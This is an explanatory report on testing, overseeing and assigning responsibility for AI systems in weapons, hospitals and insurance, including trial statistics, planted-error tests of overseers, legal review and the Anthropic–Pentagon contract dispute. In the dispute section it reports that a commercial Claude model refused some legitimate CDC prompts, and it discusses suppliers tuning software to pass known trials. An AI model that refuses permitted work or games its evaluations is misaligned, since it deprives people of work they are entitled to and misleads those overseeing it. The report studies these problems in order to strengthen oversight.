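An army that gives its drones a rule for when they lose their control link still has to test whether the drones follow the rule and whether their pilots know what it does. The table lists the checks in rough order. Lawyers should start their review during development, while the design is still easy to change, and finish it when they have the test results.

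| Check | Who does it | When to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The buyer's procurement staff, with future overseers and lawyers | Nobody can say what the system is for or what result would count as failure |
| Technical tests | The supplier, then testers who do not answer to the supplier | The system misses a requirement in conditions where people will use it |
| Tests of people and machine together | Independent testers, with ordinary overseers on an ordinary shift | The overseers miss a pass mark set beforehand |
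| Legal review | Government lawyers for a weapon; the provider or an outside assessor for a high-risk system in the EU | The intended use would be unlawful, or the evidence is too thin to tell |
| Decision | A named official with the authority to refuse | An earlier check failed and no restriction on use would solve the problem |

### Requirements that a system can fail

In the SIPRI study *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that a military should write "explicit, testable and contractable requirements" before it invites bids, because safeguards are hard to add later. The contract then sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for failures. They also want governments to publish the error rates, documents and test methods they expect, so that suppliers can design their systems accordingly.

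Requirements must be specific enough for a trial to show whether the system and its overseers meet them. "Reliably recognises armoured vehicles" is too vague to test. For the munition over the valley, a buyer could require that it wrongly match no more than 2% of civilian vehicles to its target profile in daylight, dusk and smoke, and that it turn away within one second of receiving an abort command. The buyer could also require that officers spot at least 90% of the wrong matches in time to abort.

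Before writing requirements, the buyer should ask whether a system without AI could do the job. Goussac and Boulanin think closer contact with suppliers, which Ukraine, the United States and the UK have all sought, can help raise this question, but they warn that it can also let industry shape what the military asks for. A company that sells autonomous munitions has little reason to suggest that an ordinary guided missile would be enough.

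Pressure to move quickly makes it harder to write careful requirements. Representatives of the defence technology companies Palantir and Anduril told a UK parliamentary committee that AI products develop in weeks or months, while military procurement can take decades. The US Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Goussac and Boulanin found no public explanation of how the US fits thorough legal, safety and ethical review into such a timetable.

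Armies have good reasons to deploy new systems quickly. In Ukraine, countermeasures can cancel a technical advantage within months. The UK now prefers to deliver a minimum version quickly and improve it with experience. This can be safe if the army restricts the early version to the few uses it has tested and adds others only after testing them.

### Tests in realistic and hostile conditions

Engineers can prove mathematically that some conventional systems meet their specifications. Such proofs are difficult to produce for machine learning, so buyers depend mainly on simulations and trials, which reveal only some of the ways a system might fail. Goussac and Boulanin conclude that states need either their own experts or trusted outside evaluators, and cannot simply accept a supplier's assurances.

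The UK defence ministry launched a pilot of one such facility, the AI Model Arena, in November 2025. It scores AI models against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The scores help buyers compare suppliers, but a model with a good score may still fail when it is used with a particular camera, a jammed radio link and a tired crew.

An army can choose conditions for a weapon's trials using the scenarios in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, which Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) wrote for UNIDIR. Each scenario describes a military task in a fictional war and lists conditions that can be favourable, adverse or uncertain. Users can assess an existing weapon against it, or start from the intended use and work out what a weapon would have to do to comply with the law.

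In one scenario, soldiers must keep a country road open for supply convoys while civilians still drive on it. Enemy infantry gather near a bend, where dust and vegetation limit the view. Armed fighters are clearly distinguishable from civilians in the favourable variant but not in the adverse one. If trials show that a weapon cannot tell fighters from civilians in the adverse variant, the army should not let it patrol that road by itself.

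Another scenario involves a command post in a block of flats, with smoke in the street, possible jamming and perhaps civilians on the lower floors. Its guiding questions include what the weapon does when its performance degrades, and whether its training covered local markings, such as the red crescent as well as the red cross. Testers can test both by filling a mock street with smoke to see whether the weapon holds fire, and by driving an ambulance marked with a red crescent down the same street.

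The scenarios help an army decide what to test, but they contain no performance data or legal conclusions. The army can learn how its weapon performs only by running trials.

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS called for testing that includes "realistic simulations". Stop Killer Robots urged caution about relying on these, which is sensible because a simulation contains only the problems its makers thought of or chose to include. Volvo's reconstruction of the Tempe crash, for instance, assumed ideal sensors. Simulations can cover thousands of cases cheaply, so testers should use them widely and check a sample against field trials. Some of those trials should pit the weapon against a team trying to defeat it with jammers, decoys and heat sources fitted to civilian lorries.

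### What a clean test proves

Suppose a weapon goes through 300 trials without attacking a civilian vehicle. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the test rules out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence but does not rule out lower ones. The upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean trials. The army would need about 3,000 clean trials to rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000, and about 30,000 for one in 10,000.

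An unreliable weapon can sometimes pass a test by chance. A weapon that fails once in 200 attempts has a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If a supplier runs the 300-trial test ten times on a weapon with a 1% failure rate, the chance of at least one clean run is about 40%. The contract should therefore fix the number of trials in advance and require the supplier to hand over every result.

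Trials are not independent if they repeat nearly the same situation. Driving one lorry past the weapon 300 times on a sunny afternoon shows little about how the weapon handles other lorries and nothing about how it performs in smoke. The road scenario lists five conditions with three variants each, which makes 243 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 72,900 trials. An army can instead test the worst combinations it expects to meet and forbid use in conditions that its tests do not cover.

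### Planting errors to test the overseer

Organisations often check the procedures for oversight without measuring whether it works. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) matched the Act's requirements with ways to verify them. They distinguish controls, which concern procedures and safeguards, from tests, which measure behaviour. All seven of their checks for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over or that logs are tamper-evident, whereas five of the seven for technical robustness are tests.

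The list is not meant to be exhaustive, but the gap matters because the AI Act lets the provider of a hiring program check for itself whether the program meets the Act's requirements (a "conformity assessment"). The supermarket that uses the program therefore has good reason to run its own test.

To measure how well an overseer catches errors, testers collect outputs whose correct answers they know, plant errors among them and record which outputs the overseer rejects. The errors should be ones the system made in technical tests, because invented errors may be too easy to spot. Some should be omissions, such as a haemorrhage that the software did not flag. Overseers should work at their normal pace for a full shift, without knowing which outputs are wrong.

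Testers have to compromise on how many errors to plant. If 1% of outputs are wrong, as they might be in real use, an overseer has to review 10,000 outputs to see 100 errors. If 30% are wrong, as in the later cases of the mammography experiment, the test is much shorter, but overseers may learn to expect errors. Testers could run a long session with few errors and a short one with many. If overseers pass only the short one, they have not shown that they can stay alert.

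Small tests also give imprecise estimates. An overseer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If she catches 60 of 100, the interval narrows to between 50% and 69%.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Testers need two numbers for each overseer:

- Hit rate = errors rejected ÷ all errors
- False-alarm rate = correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs

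The hit rate alone can mislead. Someone who rejects 60% of all outputs at random will catch about 60% of the errors without being able to recognise any of them.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from work on radar, uses both rates to separate a person's ability from their caution. It assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion, that errors arouse more on average, and that the overseer rejects an output when her suspicion passes a threshold. If suspicion follows a normal curve of the same width for errors and for correct outputs, then:

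- Sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- Threshold: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is 0.253 and z(0.05) is −1.645. A sensitivity of 0 means the overseer cannot tell errors from correct outputs. She leans towards accepting outputs if the threshold is positive and towards rejecting them if it is negative.

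Suppose an overseer reviews 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are wrong. She catches 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct outputs. She therefore stops 60 errors, misses 40 and rejects 495 correct outputs, so 89% of her 555 overrides are mistaken. Correct outputs outnumber errors by 99 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many mistaken overrides. A high share of mistaken overrides is therefore not a sign of carelessness here.

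Her sensitivity is 0.253 + 1.645, or about 1.90, and her threshold is about 0.70. The table shows what would happen if she kept the same sensitivity but changed her threshold.

| Threshold | Errors stopped | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Mistaken overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.38 (slow to reject) | 33 | 67 | 99 | 75% |
| 0.70 (as above) | 60 | 40 | 495 | 89% |
| −0.11 (quick to reject) | 85 | 15 | 1,980 | 96% |

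Telling overseers to be more suspicious may only lower their threshold for flagging errors. To catch more errors without more false alarms, overseers need greater sensitivity, which might come from a better display or from practice on the system's known errors. Measuring sensitivity and threshold before and after such a change shows which of them it affected.

The formulas do not work if an overseer catches every planted error, because z(1) is infinite. Testers can then plant more errors or harder ones.

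### When mistaken overrides are worth it

If the overseer's decision is final, she leaves 535 wrong outcomes, whereas the machine alone would have left 100. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, she achieves error detection but not synergy. She wrongly rejects 8.25 correct outputs for each error she stops, so she still reduces harm overall if an uncaught error does more than 8.25 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. The ratio must be somewhat higher to justify the cost of employing her.

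An army might accept this ratio for the munition in the valley, but probably not for a ship's defence against missiles, where each wrongful rejection could let a missile through.

Rejected outputs can also go to a second reviewer. If a senior radiologist spends two minutes on each of the 555 overrides, the work takes 18.5 hours. Assuming she judges them correctly, that is little time for finding 60 missed haemorrhages, at about 18.5 minutes each. An organisation should therefore decide what happens after an override before it sets a pass mark for its overseers.

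As the machine improves, the overseer rejects more correct outputs for each error she stops. If only 0.1% of the 10,000 outputs are wrong and her rates stay the same, she stops 6 errors and rejects about 500 correct outputs, or roughly 83 for each error stopped. Oversight that was worthwhile for the old version may then do more harm than good.

### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This duty applies to states that buy weapons as well as those that make them.

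The words "in some or all circumstances" allow lawyers to approve a weapon for some uses only. They might find that the munition could lawfully search an empty valley but not a town, and approve it only for empty valleys. They cannot decide in advance whether every future attack will be proportionate, because that depends on the target and the civilians nearby, but they can ask whether a commander will know enough about the weapon to make that judgement. To answer that, they need the results of the technical tests, including how often the weapon makes wrong matches in each condition.

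The July 2026 draft of the CCW text suggests grounds for refusing a weapon's use. It keeps the ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, and requires predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC argued that these provisions put the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. If a weapon attacks civilian lorries in smoke and its engineers cannot explain why or predict when, lawyers have good reason to refuse its use wherever smoke is likely.

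Article 36 does not define "new" or "weapon, means or method of warfare". A government might decide that software that ranks targets for an officer needs no review because it does not fire a weapon, even though its rankings influence whom the army attacks. Goussac and Boulanin note that some military AI may fall outside the article for this reason. An army can avoid the problem by reviewing any software that helps to select targets, whether or not the treaty requires it.

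Many states have a legal duty to review their weapons, as Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) points out, but few are publicly known to have a regular procedure for doing so. States do not have to publish their reviews, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government that discloses nothing conducts them at all. Ukraine's Brave1 programme, through which military units can buy new technology directly, reportedly requires a legal and ethical review, but little is known about how this review works.

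Some governments have begun to compare their methods of legal review. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Copeland and Liivoja, 2025) reports on a meeting that Australia convened in Geneva in March 2025, the third in a series, where government experts presented their national practices. Such meetings can improve the reviews that some states already conduct, but they do not oblige other states to start conducting reviews.

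### The decision to approve or refuse

Somebody then has to take responsibility for the result. For some American weapons, that is the panel of senior officials who conduct the Pentagon's review, and in a hospital it might be the medical director. The decision-maker should not be the manager whose success depends on delivering the system on time.

The organisation should set pass marks before testing and base any refusal on them. Otherwise, officials who have spent a great deal on a system will be tempted to accept whatever their overseers achieved, even if they caught only 60% of errors. Pass marks also protect suppliers from arbitrary refusals. For a weapon, Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest asking whether it would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous weapon used for the same purpose.

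If a system fails only in certain conditions, the official can approve it for use in others, as long as users can recognise the unsafe conditions and stop using the system when they arise. The written decision should identify the software version, the conditions tested, the known failures, the restrictions and the person who decided. Without that record, nobody can tell later whether an accident involved a risk that the official accepted or one that the tests missed.

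### Updates and systems that learn

A test result applies to the version tested. The December 2025 CCW draft called for a review of modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant" to prevent overly permissive readings. That concern is reasonable because engineers often cannot tell how much a change to a machine-learning system matters until they test it. But requiring a full legal review of every change, even a corrected spelling mistake on a display, would waste lawyers' time.

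An army can run a fixed set of trials after every update and repeat the full tests and legal review if the results change materially. It should keep some of the trials secret from the supplier, who could otherwise adjust the software to pass them. An update meant to affect targeting should always lead to a full review.

Overseers also need retesting after an update, because it can remove the errors they have learned to look for and introduce others. If the update makes errors rarer, they may also pay less attention. A hospital that changes its head-scan software should therefore retest its radiologists by planting the kinds of errors the new version makes.

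Some suppliers offer AI as a service and update it continuously through the cloud. Goussac and Boulanin observe that this conflicts with the usual procurement assumption that the buyer tests a finished product. They suggest that the contract provide for repeated legal assessments and require suppliers to share the documents needed for them. The contract could also bar the supplier from installing an update until the buyer has tested it.

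A system that learns during use is even harder to review, because it may no longer behave like the version that passed. The simplest solution is to stop it from learning while in service. Engineers can train a new version on the data it collects, test that version and then release it. This delays improvements, which could make a drone useless if the enemy changes its camouflage or jamming every few weeks. An army facing this could prepare a set of trials that takes hours instead of months, and keep the new version within tight limits on area, time and targets until it passes the full tests.

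## Staffing, monitoring and responsibility during use

A system and its overseers can pass every test and still fail a year later. Trained staff leave, caseloads grow, and people stop looking closely at a machine that is nearly always right. The organisation therefore has to maintain the conditions under which its overseers passed, and notice when they get worse. If the system harms someone anyway, courts and employers have to decide who is responsible.

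### What has to stay in place

Gaube and colleagues list available time, resources and clear responsibilities among the organisational factors in oversight, but give no figures. A hospital group can get figures from its own tests. For example, if its radiologists passed the tests with three minutes per scan, and 40 scans arrive each hour, it needs at least two radiologists reviewing scans at all times.

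People on duty = cases per hour × minutes per case ÷ (60 × share of the hour free for reviewing)

If phone calls and breaks leave 75% of each hour for reviewing, the group needs 2.7 people on duty at a time, which rounds up to three. Filling one post day and night takes 168 hours a week. A radiologist who works 33 hours a week, after leave, sickness and training, covers about a fifth of that, so three posts need about 15 radiologists. With only ten, the group would have about two minutes per scan, and nobody has tested its radiologists at that speed. The group should use the software on fewer scans or hire more people.

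Overseers also need the authority to stop the system without being penalized for it. The penalty is usually informal. A radiologist who switches off the software at 2 a.m. may create a backlog that her colleagues have to clear without help, and they will complain to her. The hospital can plan extra staff for such backlogs and keep good-faith stops out of performance reviews. An inspector can check for penalties by asking what happened to the last few people who stopped the system.

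Staff need practice at working without the system too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop. Airlines have a similar problem, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often. Regular sessions without the system reduce accuracy somewhat if the software is good, but they show how well staff would cope if it failed.

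An escalation route specifies whom an overseer should call about a case she cannot resolve, how long she should wait and what the system does meanwhile. A radiologist might call a senior colleague first and then a safety officer. At night, the rule might be that the radiologist's own reading stands if neither answers within ten minutes. Without such a rule, the software's output may stand if nobody answers.

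### Records and warning signs

For each case, the hospital should record the software version, what the overseer saw, when she opened the images, when she decided, and whether her decision took effect. It should add the true outcome once a later scan or operation reveals it. Rosters should show who was on duty and how many cases they had. The hospital should log stops and escalations separately, including how long each call waited for an answer. The AI Act makes deployers keep logs for six months, which is too short to reveal a slow loss of skill, so the hospital should keep summary figures for years.

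The table assumes that the software is wrong on 1% of scans and that radiologists caught 80% of planted errors before launch. No law sets these thresholds. They are worked examples, and each organisation has to derive its own.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check it | Investigate | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides near zero | An update removed most of the errors | Specialists reread 1,000 approved scans | Two or fewer overrides in 1,000 scans | The specialists find six or more missed errors |
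| Approvals within seconds | Radiologists studied the images before opening the approval form | Compare approval times with how long the images were on screen | Over 5% of approvals are faster than the quickest careful reader in the tests | Over 20% are, and the images were not open |
| Planted errors missed | This month's errors were unusually hard | Other specialists try the same set | 12 or fewer caught out of 20 | 10 or fewer, and the set was no harder than usual |
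| Nobody stops the system | Nothing happened that called for a stop | Run an unannounced drill | No stop or drill in three months | The overseer cannot stop it, or is afraid to |
| Managers reverse overrides | The overseers were wrong | A specialist judges the cases without knowing who decided what | Managers reverse more than a quarter | Managers reverse them without looking at the scans |

If radiologists caught 80% of the errors in testing, they should make about eight justified overrides in 1,000 scans containing ten errors, plus some mistaken ones. If they were still catching errors at that rate, they would make two or fewer justified overrides only a little over 1% of the time. Specialists who then reread the approved scans should find about two missed errors if oversight is working, and about ten if the radiologists have stopped catching errors.

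Chance affects the results of the planted-error test as well. A team that still catches 80% of errors on average will catch 12 or fewer out of 20 about 3% of the time. If the hospital runs this test every month, it has roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one needless investigation a year. That is acceptable if an investigation means rereading scans, but unfair if it means a disciplinary hearing.

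Staff also adapt to whatever their managers measure. If managers ask about approvals that took less than 40 seconds, some people will keep the file open longer without reviewing it more carefully. Planted errors are harder to game, so if approval times look acceptable but staff miss the planted errors, the hospital should rely on the planted-error results.

Suspending a system can also do harm. Without the software, urgent scans may wait in the queue, so the hospital should decide before launch who will read them. An army will rarely use the munition over the valley often enough to calculate such rates, so it should suspend use if the munition even once attacks a civilian vehicle and the army's engineers cannot explain why.

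### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes nominal human review at an American health insurer. Cigna's software compared the treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. When the two did not match, the software passed the claim to a company doctor, who signed the denial. Over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting 50 denials took about ten seconds.

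At that speed, all the reviews took about 100 hours. Spending two minutes on each claim would have taken 10,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 31 doctors over the two months. Cigna had appointed medically qualified reviewers, but they had far too little time to review the claims.

Cigna disputed the account. It said that the software only matched codes and involved no AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. This defence has some merit, because if a policy never covers a test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor may have nothing to add and a quick signature does no harm. But then the company should say that software makes the decision. Many American states require a doctor to examine a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, on the assumption that medical judgement can change the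 result.

Doctors could estimate how many denials were wrong by reviewing a random sample again with the patients' files. If they reversed even 5% of the sample, that would imply about 15,000 wrongful denials in the two months. Counting complaints would not have revealed this, because Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, according to documents ProPublica obtained.

### Whether anyone is responsible

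Reviewers who sign without looking can at least be identified, but some philosophers argue that when machines learn, there may be nobody to blame. In *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) started from the ordinary view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough knowledge and control to prevent it. A machine that keeps learning can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes no one can fairly be blamed.

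Robert Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to war in an article also called *Killer Robots*. He held that fighting justly requires someone to be answerable for the deaths, and asked who that would be if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned the army about the weapon's limits, or the commander, whose orders did not determine what the weapon attacked. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

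The usual reply is that commanders, developers and states remain responsible because they made the earlier decisions. A commander who sends an unpredictable weapon into a town has taken a risk that others can judge, even if nobody could have predicted which house it would hit. She is responsible because of what she did before losing control, like the drunk driver in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account. Developers are responsible for concealing a bad test result. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do, and in 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed the principle that accountability cannot pass to machines. Daniel Tigard adds in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding someone responsible can mean demanding an explanation or a remedy as well as assigning blame.

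This reply works well when somebody took an unreasonable risk, and it applies to the weapons described so far because people wrote or trained their target profiles. It works less well if everyone tested carefully and set tight limits, but the weapon still killed a family through a fault no one could have foreseen. The state can then owe compensation even though no individual deserves punishment, as with other accidents. Sparrow would not accept that for deliberate killing. A more common difficulty is that dozens of people each contribute a little to a failure, and investigators find it easier to blame one of them.

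### The operator in Tempe

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how the nearest human operator tends to take the blame for a failure over which they had little control. She compared the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator's blame protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

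After the Uber crash in Tempe, an Arizona county attorney found in March 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The NTSB faulted Uber as well as the inattentive operator. It criticised the company's risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators and its failure to deal with their complacency. Uber had put two people in each test car until autumn 2017, then removed one. Its supervisors could check video of the remaining operator but rarely did.

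Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. An attentive person in her seat would have had time to react, so she had some control and gave it up. But judging by the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited, a lapse was likely, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed it. It is fair to blame her for not watching the road, but much less fair that she was the only one to face criminal charges. There was also no responsibility gap, since people at Uber had decided to suppress braking and to rely on a single operator.

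On Hawley's account, the Patriot director in the F-18 shootdown is a clearer crumple zone. Gaube and colleagues warn of the same danger when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so. Investigators can guard against it by asking whether a competent, attentive person in the same position would have prevented the harm, and whether an ordinary person could have stayed attentive in that job. If the answer to either question is no, they should look at whoever designed the job.

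### When commanders are liable

A commander is criminally liable for war crimes that she commits or orders. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, she is also liable for crimes by subordinates under her effective control if she knew or should have known of them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The International Criminal Court's statute uses "should have known", while customary law uses the somewhat narrower "had reason to know".

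The doctrine is a poor fit for autonomous weapons, because a machine cannot commit a crime and so cannot be the guilty subordinate. Suppose a colonel lets several officers launch the munition over the valley, and it hits a tractor. If the officers honestly and reasonably expected it to hit only armour, they have probably committed no war crime, so the colonel has no crime to answer for. The Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, but the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in some cases, so the outcome may depend on the court.

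If the colonel has read three reports of burning tractors and authorises a fourth launch without changing anything, a prosecutor can argue that he knew what would happen and is directly responsible. Good monitoring records therefore make it harder for commanders to plead ignorance. That gives a cynical commander a reason not to keep any, which the "should have known" standard is meant to remove. Armies can also punish carelessness that is not a war crime. American military law, for instance, makes negligent dereliction of duty an offence.

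### When manufacturers pay

An injured civilian usually needs compensation more than a conviction. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for injury caused by a defective product, even without negligence. As Bauer notes, the directive also requires disclosure of evidence and in some cases lets courts presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the injury, including when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers can rebut these presumptions. A separate AI Liability Directive would have eased the burden of proof further, but the Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025.

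Suppose head-scan software and the radiologist both miss a haemorrhage, and the patient suffers brain damage. If the software was defective, the radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, though the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital. This rule works against the moral crumple zone, in which the human operator takes the blame for a system's failure. The patient still has to establish a defect, and software that misses one haemorrhage in 100 may be as safe as people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer will probably point to its instruction to check every scan. The patient can answer that courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes tired radiologists trusting a good tool.

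If the supermarket's scoring program wrongly rejected an applicant, the directive would not help her. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or a lost job by itself, so she would have to rely on equality or data protection law.

Contracts could fill some of the gaps. Bauer argues that until the AI Act's oversight duties apply, clients will learn whether a supplier's human backup is real mainly from what the supplier will pledge. The supplier could promise a payment if the AI fails and the supplier's staff do not correct the failure. A supplier with competent reviewers would seldom have to pay, so a large pledge would be a sign of real oversight.

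The client can collect only if it can prove the failure, so a pledge equal to its loss is too small on average. In Bauer's formal model, the pledge must be at least this multiple of the loss:

1 ÷ [p × (1 − s)]

Here *p* is the basic chance of proving a failure, and *s* is the share of that chance lost because the checking tool runs on the same AI model as the system and makes the same mistakes. If *p* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.25, the client can prove 60% of failures and needs a pledge of 1.67 times its loss. Better logs and an independent checking tool might raise the chance of proof to 90%, which would reduce the required pledge to 1.11 times the loss.

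Courts may refuse to enforce the part of a pledge that exceeds the client's actual loss, treating it as a penalty. In English law, they do so if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the client. Bauer supposes that a court might recognise the upkeep of human backup as such an interest, but only in a market where pledges distinguish good suppliers from bad ones. Pledges do that only if courts enforce them, so expectations can be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects courts to award no more than the actual loss, pledges don't distinguish suppliers, and courts therefore find no interest to protect. Bauer proves that this outcome is always possible. A second outcome, in which courts enforce larger pledges, exists only where the law would allow a high enough multiple. If insurers withdraw cover deeply and for long enough, they can eliminate the second outcome, and restoring the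 cover does not bring it back.

A proof checker has verified the core of this argument, but the argument's relevance depends on how real courts behave. Bauer calibrated the numbers instead of estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has recognised the interest. The "penalties" are sums that companies agree between themselves. The result is not evidence that fining companies or punishing overseers would improve oversight.

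### Suppliers' terms and the Anthropic dispute

A supplier can also restrict by contract how its customer uses the AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this for use in autonomous weapons, and its dispute with the Pentagon went to two federal courts. The timeline is based on the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which uses the administration's name for the Department of Defense.

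| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Pentagon awards Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use rule out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |
| Autumn 2025 | The Pentagon demands "all lawful uses". Anthropic agrees to drop most restrictions but keeps these two |
| 24 February 2026 | Defence secretary Pete Hegseth sets a three-day deadline. He threatens to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions |
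| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announces the designation and bars military contractors from doing business with the company |
| 9 March | Anthropic challenges the designation in San Francisco and Washington, under two different laws |
| 8 April | The Washington appeals court refuses to suspend the designation during the case |
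| 27 August | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The Washington appeals court upholds the designation under the other law, by 2 votes to 1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was conditional. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted partly autonomous weapons and wrote that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he considered today's frontier AI "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

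The Pentagon's objection was mainly about who decides. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called access for all lawful purposes a "simple, commonsense request" and said that no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions, Common Dreams reported. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche likewise said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Emil Michael, an under secretary, said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception. Anthropic replied that it had never sought a part in operational decisions and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

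Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to control operations beyond its terms of use. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. The appeals court's majority disagreed about retaliation. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority considered the supply-risk designation reasonable and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried at the same hearing that the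 model was "still unpredictable", which was much the same reason Anthropic had given for keeping it out of autonomous weapons.

For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its supply chain under the law that the appeals court considered, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors. Anthropic has requested a rehearing, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The full court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. Congress may also intervene. In July, *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported that a defence bill would forbid designating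 American companies as supply-chain risks for declining contract terms.

The restriction was a weak control even while it was in force. Lin found that it was purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. If an officer had used Claude to select and attack targets without human involvement, the company would have learned of it only from someone else. The Pentagon could also turn to competitors, and Hegseth told Anthropic that many of them had never raised such concerns.

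Training the restriction into the model would make it harder to ignore, but the model might then refuse legitimate work. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the CDC, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. The appeals court's fear of unexpected failure applies more to a trained-in restriction than to a contract clause.

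Suppliers have knowledge that customers need. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from understanding how the models fail, and a supplier that knows its product is unfit for some use should say so. The Pentagon also has a point that voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. A law or a published military policy could impose the same restriction more legitimately than a supplier can, and inspectors with access to classified systems could check compliance.

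Anthropic's restriction also covered only weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. An officer who spent a few seconds looking at each target Claude proposed, and approved them all, would have complied.

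## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have both used software that proposes targets for officers to approve. These decision-support systems fall largely outside the CCW experts' characterization of an autonomous weapon because a person makes the final decision. Human control can still be inadequate, since an officer can approve a target without the time or evidence to judge it.

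### From data to strike

Armies choose some targets days or years in advance and others during a mission. The table shows the steps for a target chosen in advance, such as an enemy headquarters. Practice differs between armies, and commanders in a hurry may shorten or skip steps.

| Stage | What people do | Where software can enter |
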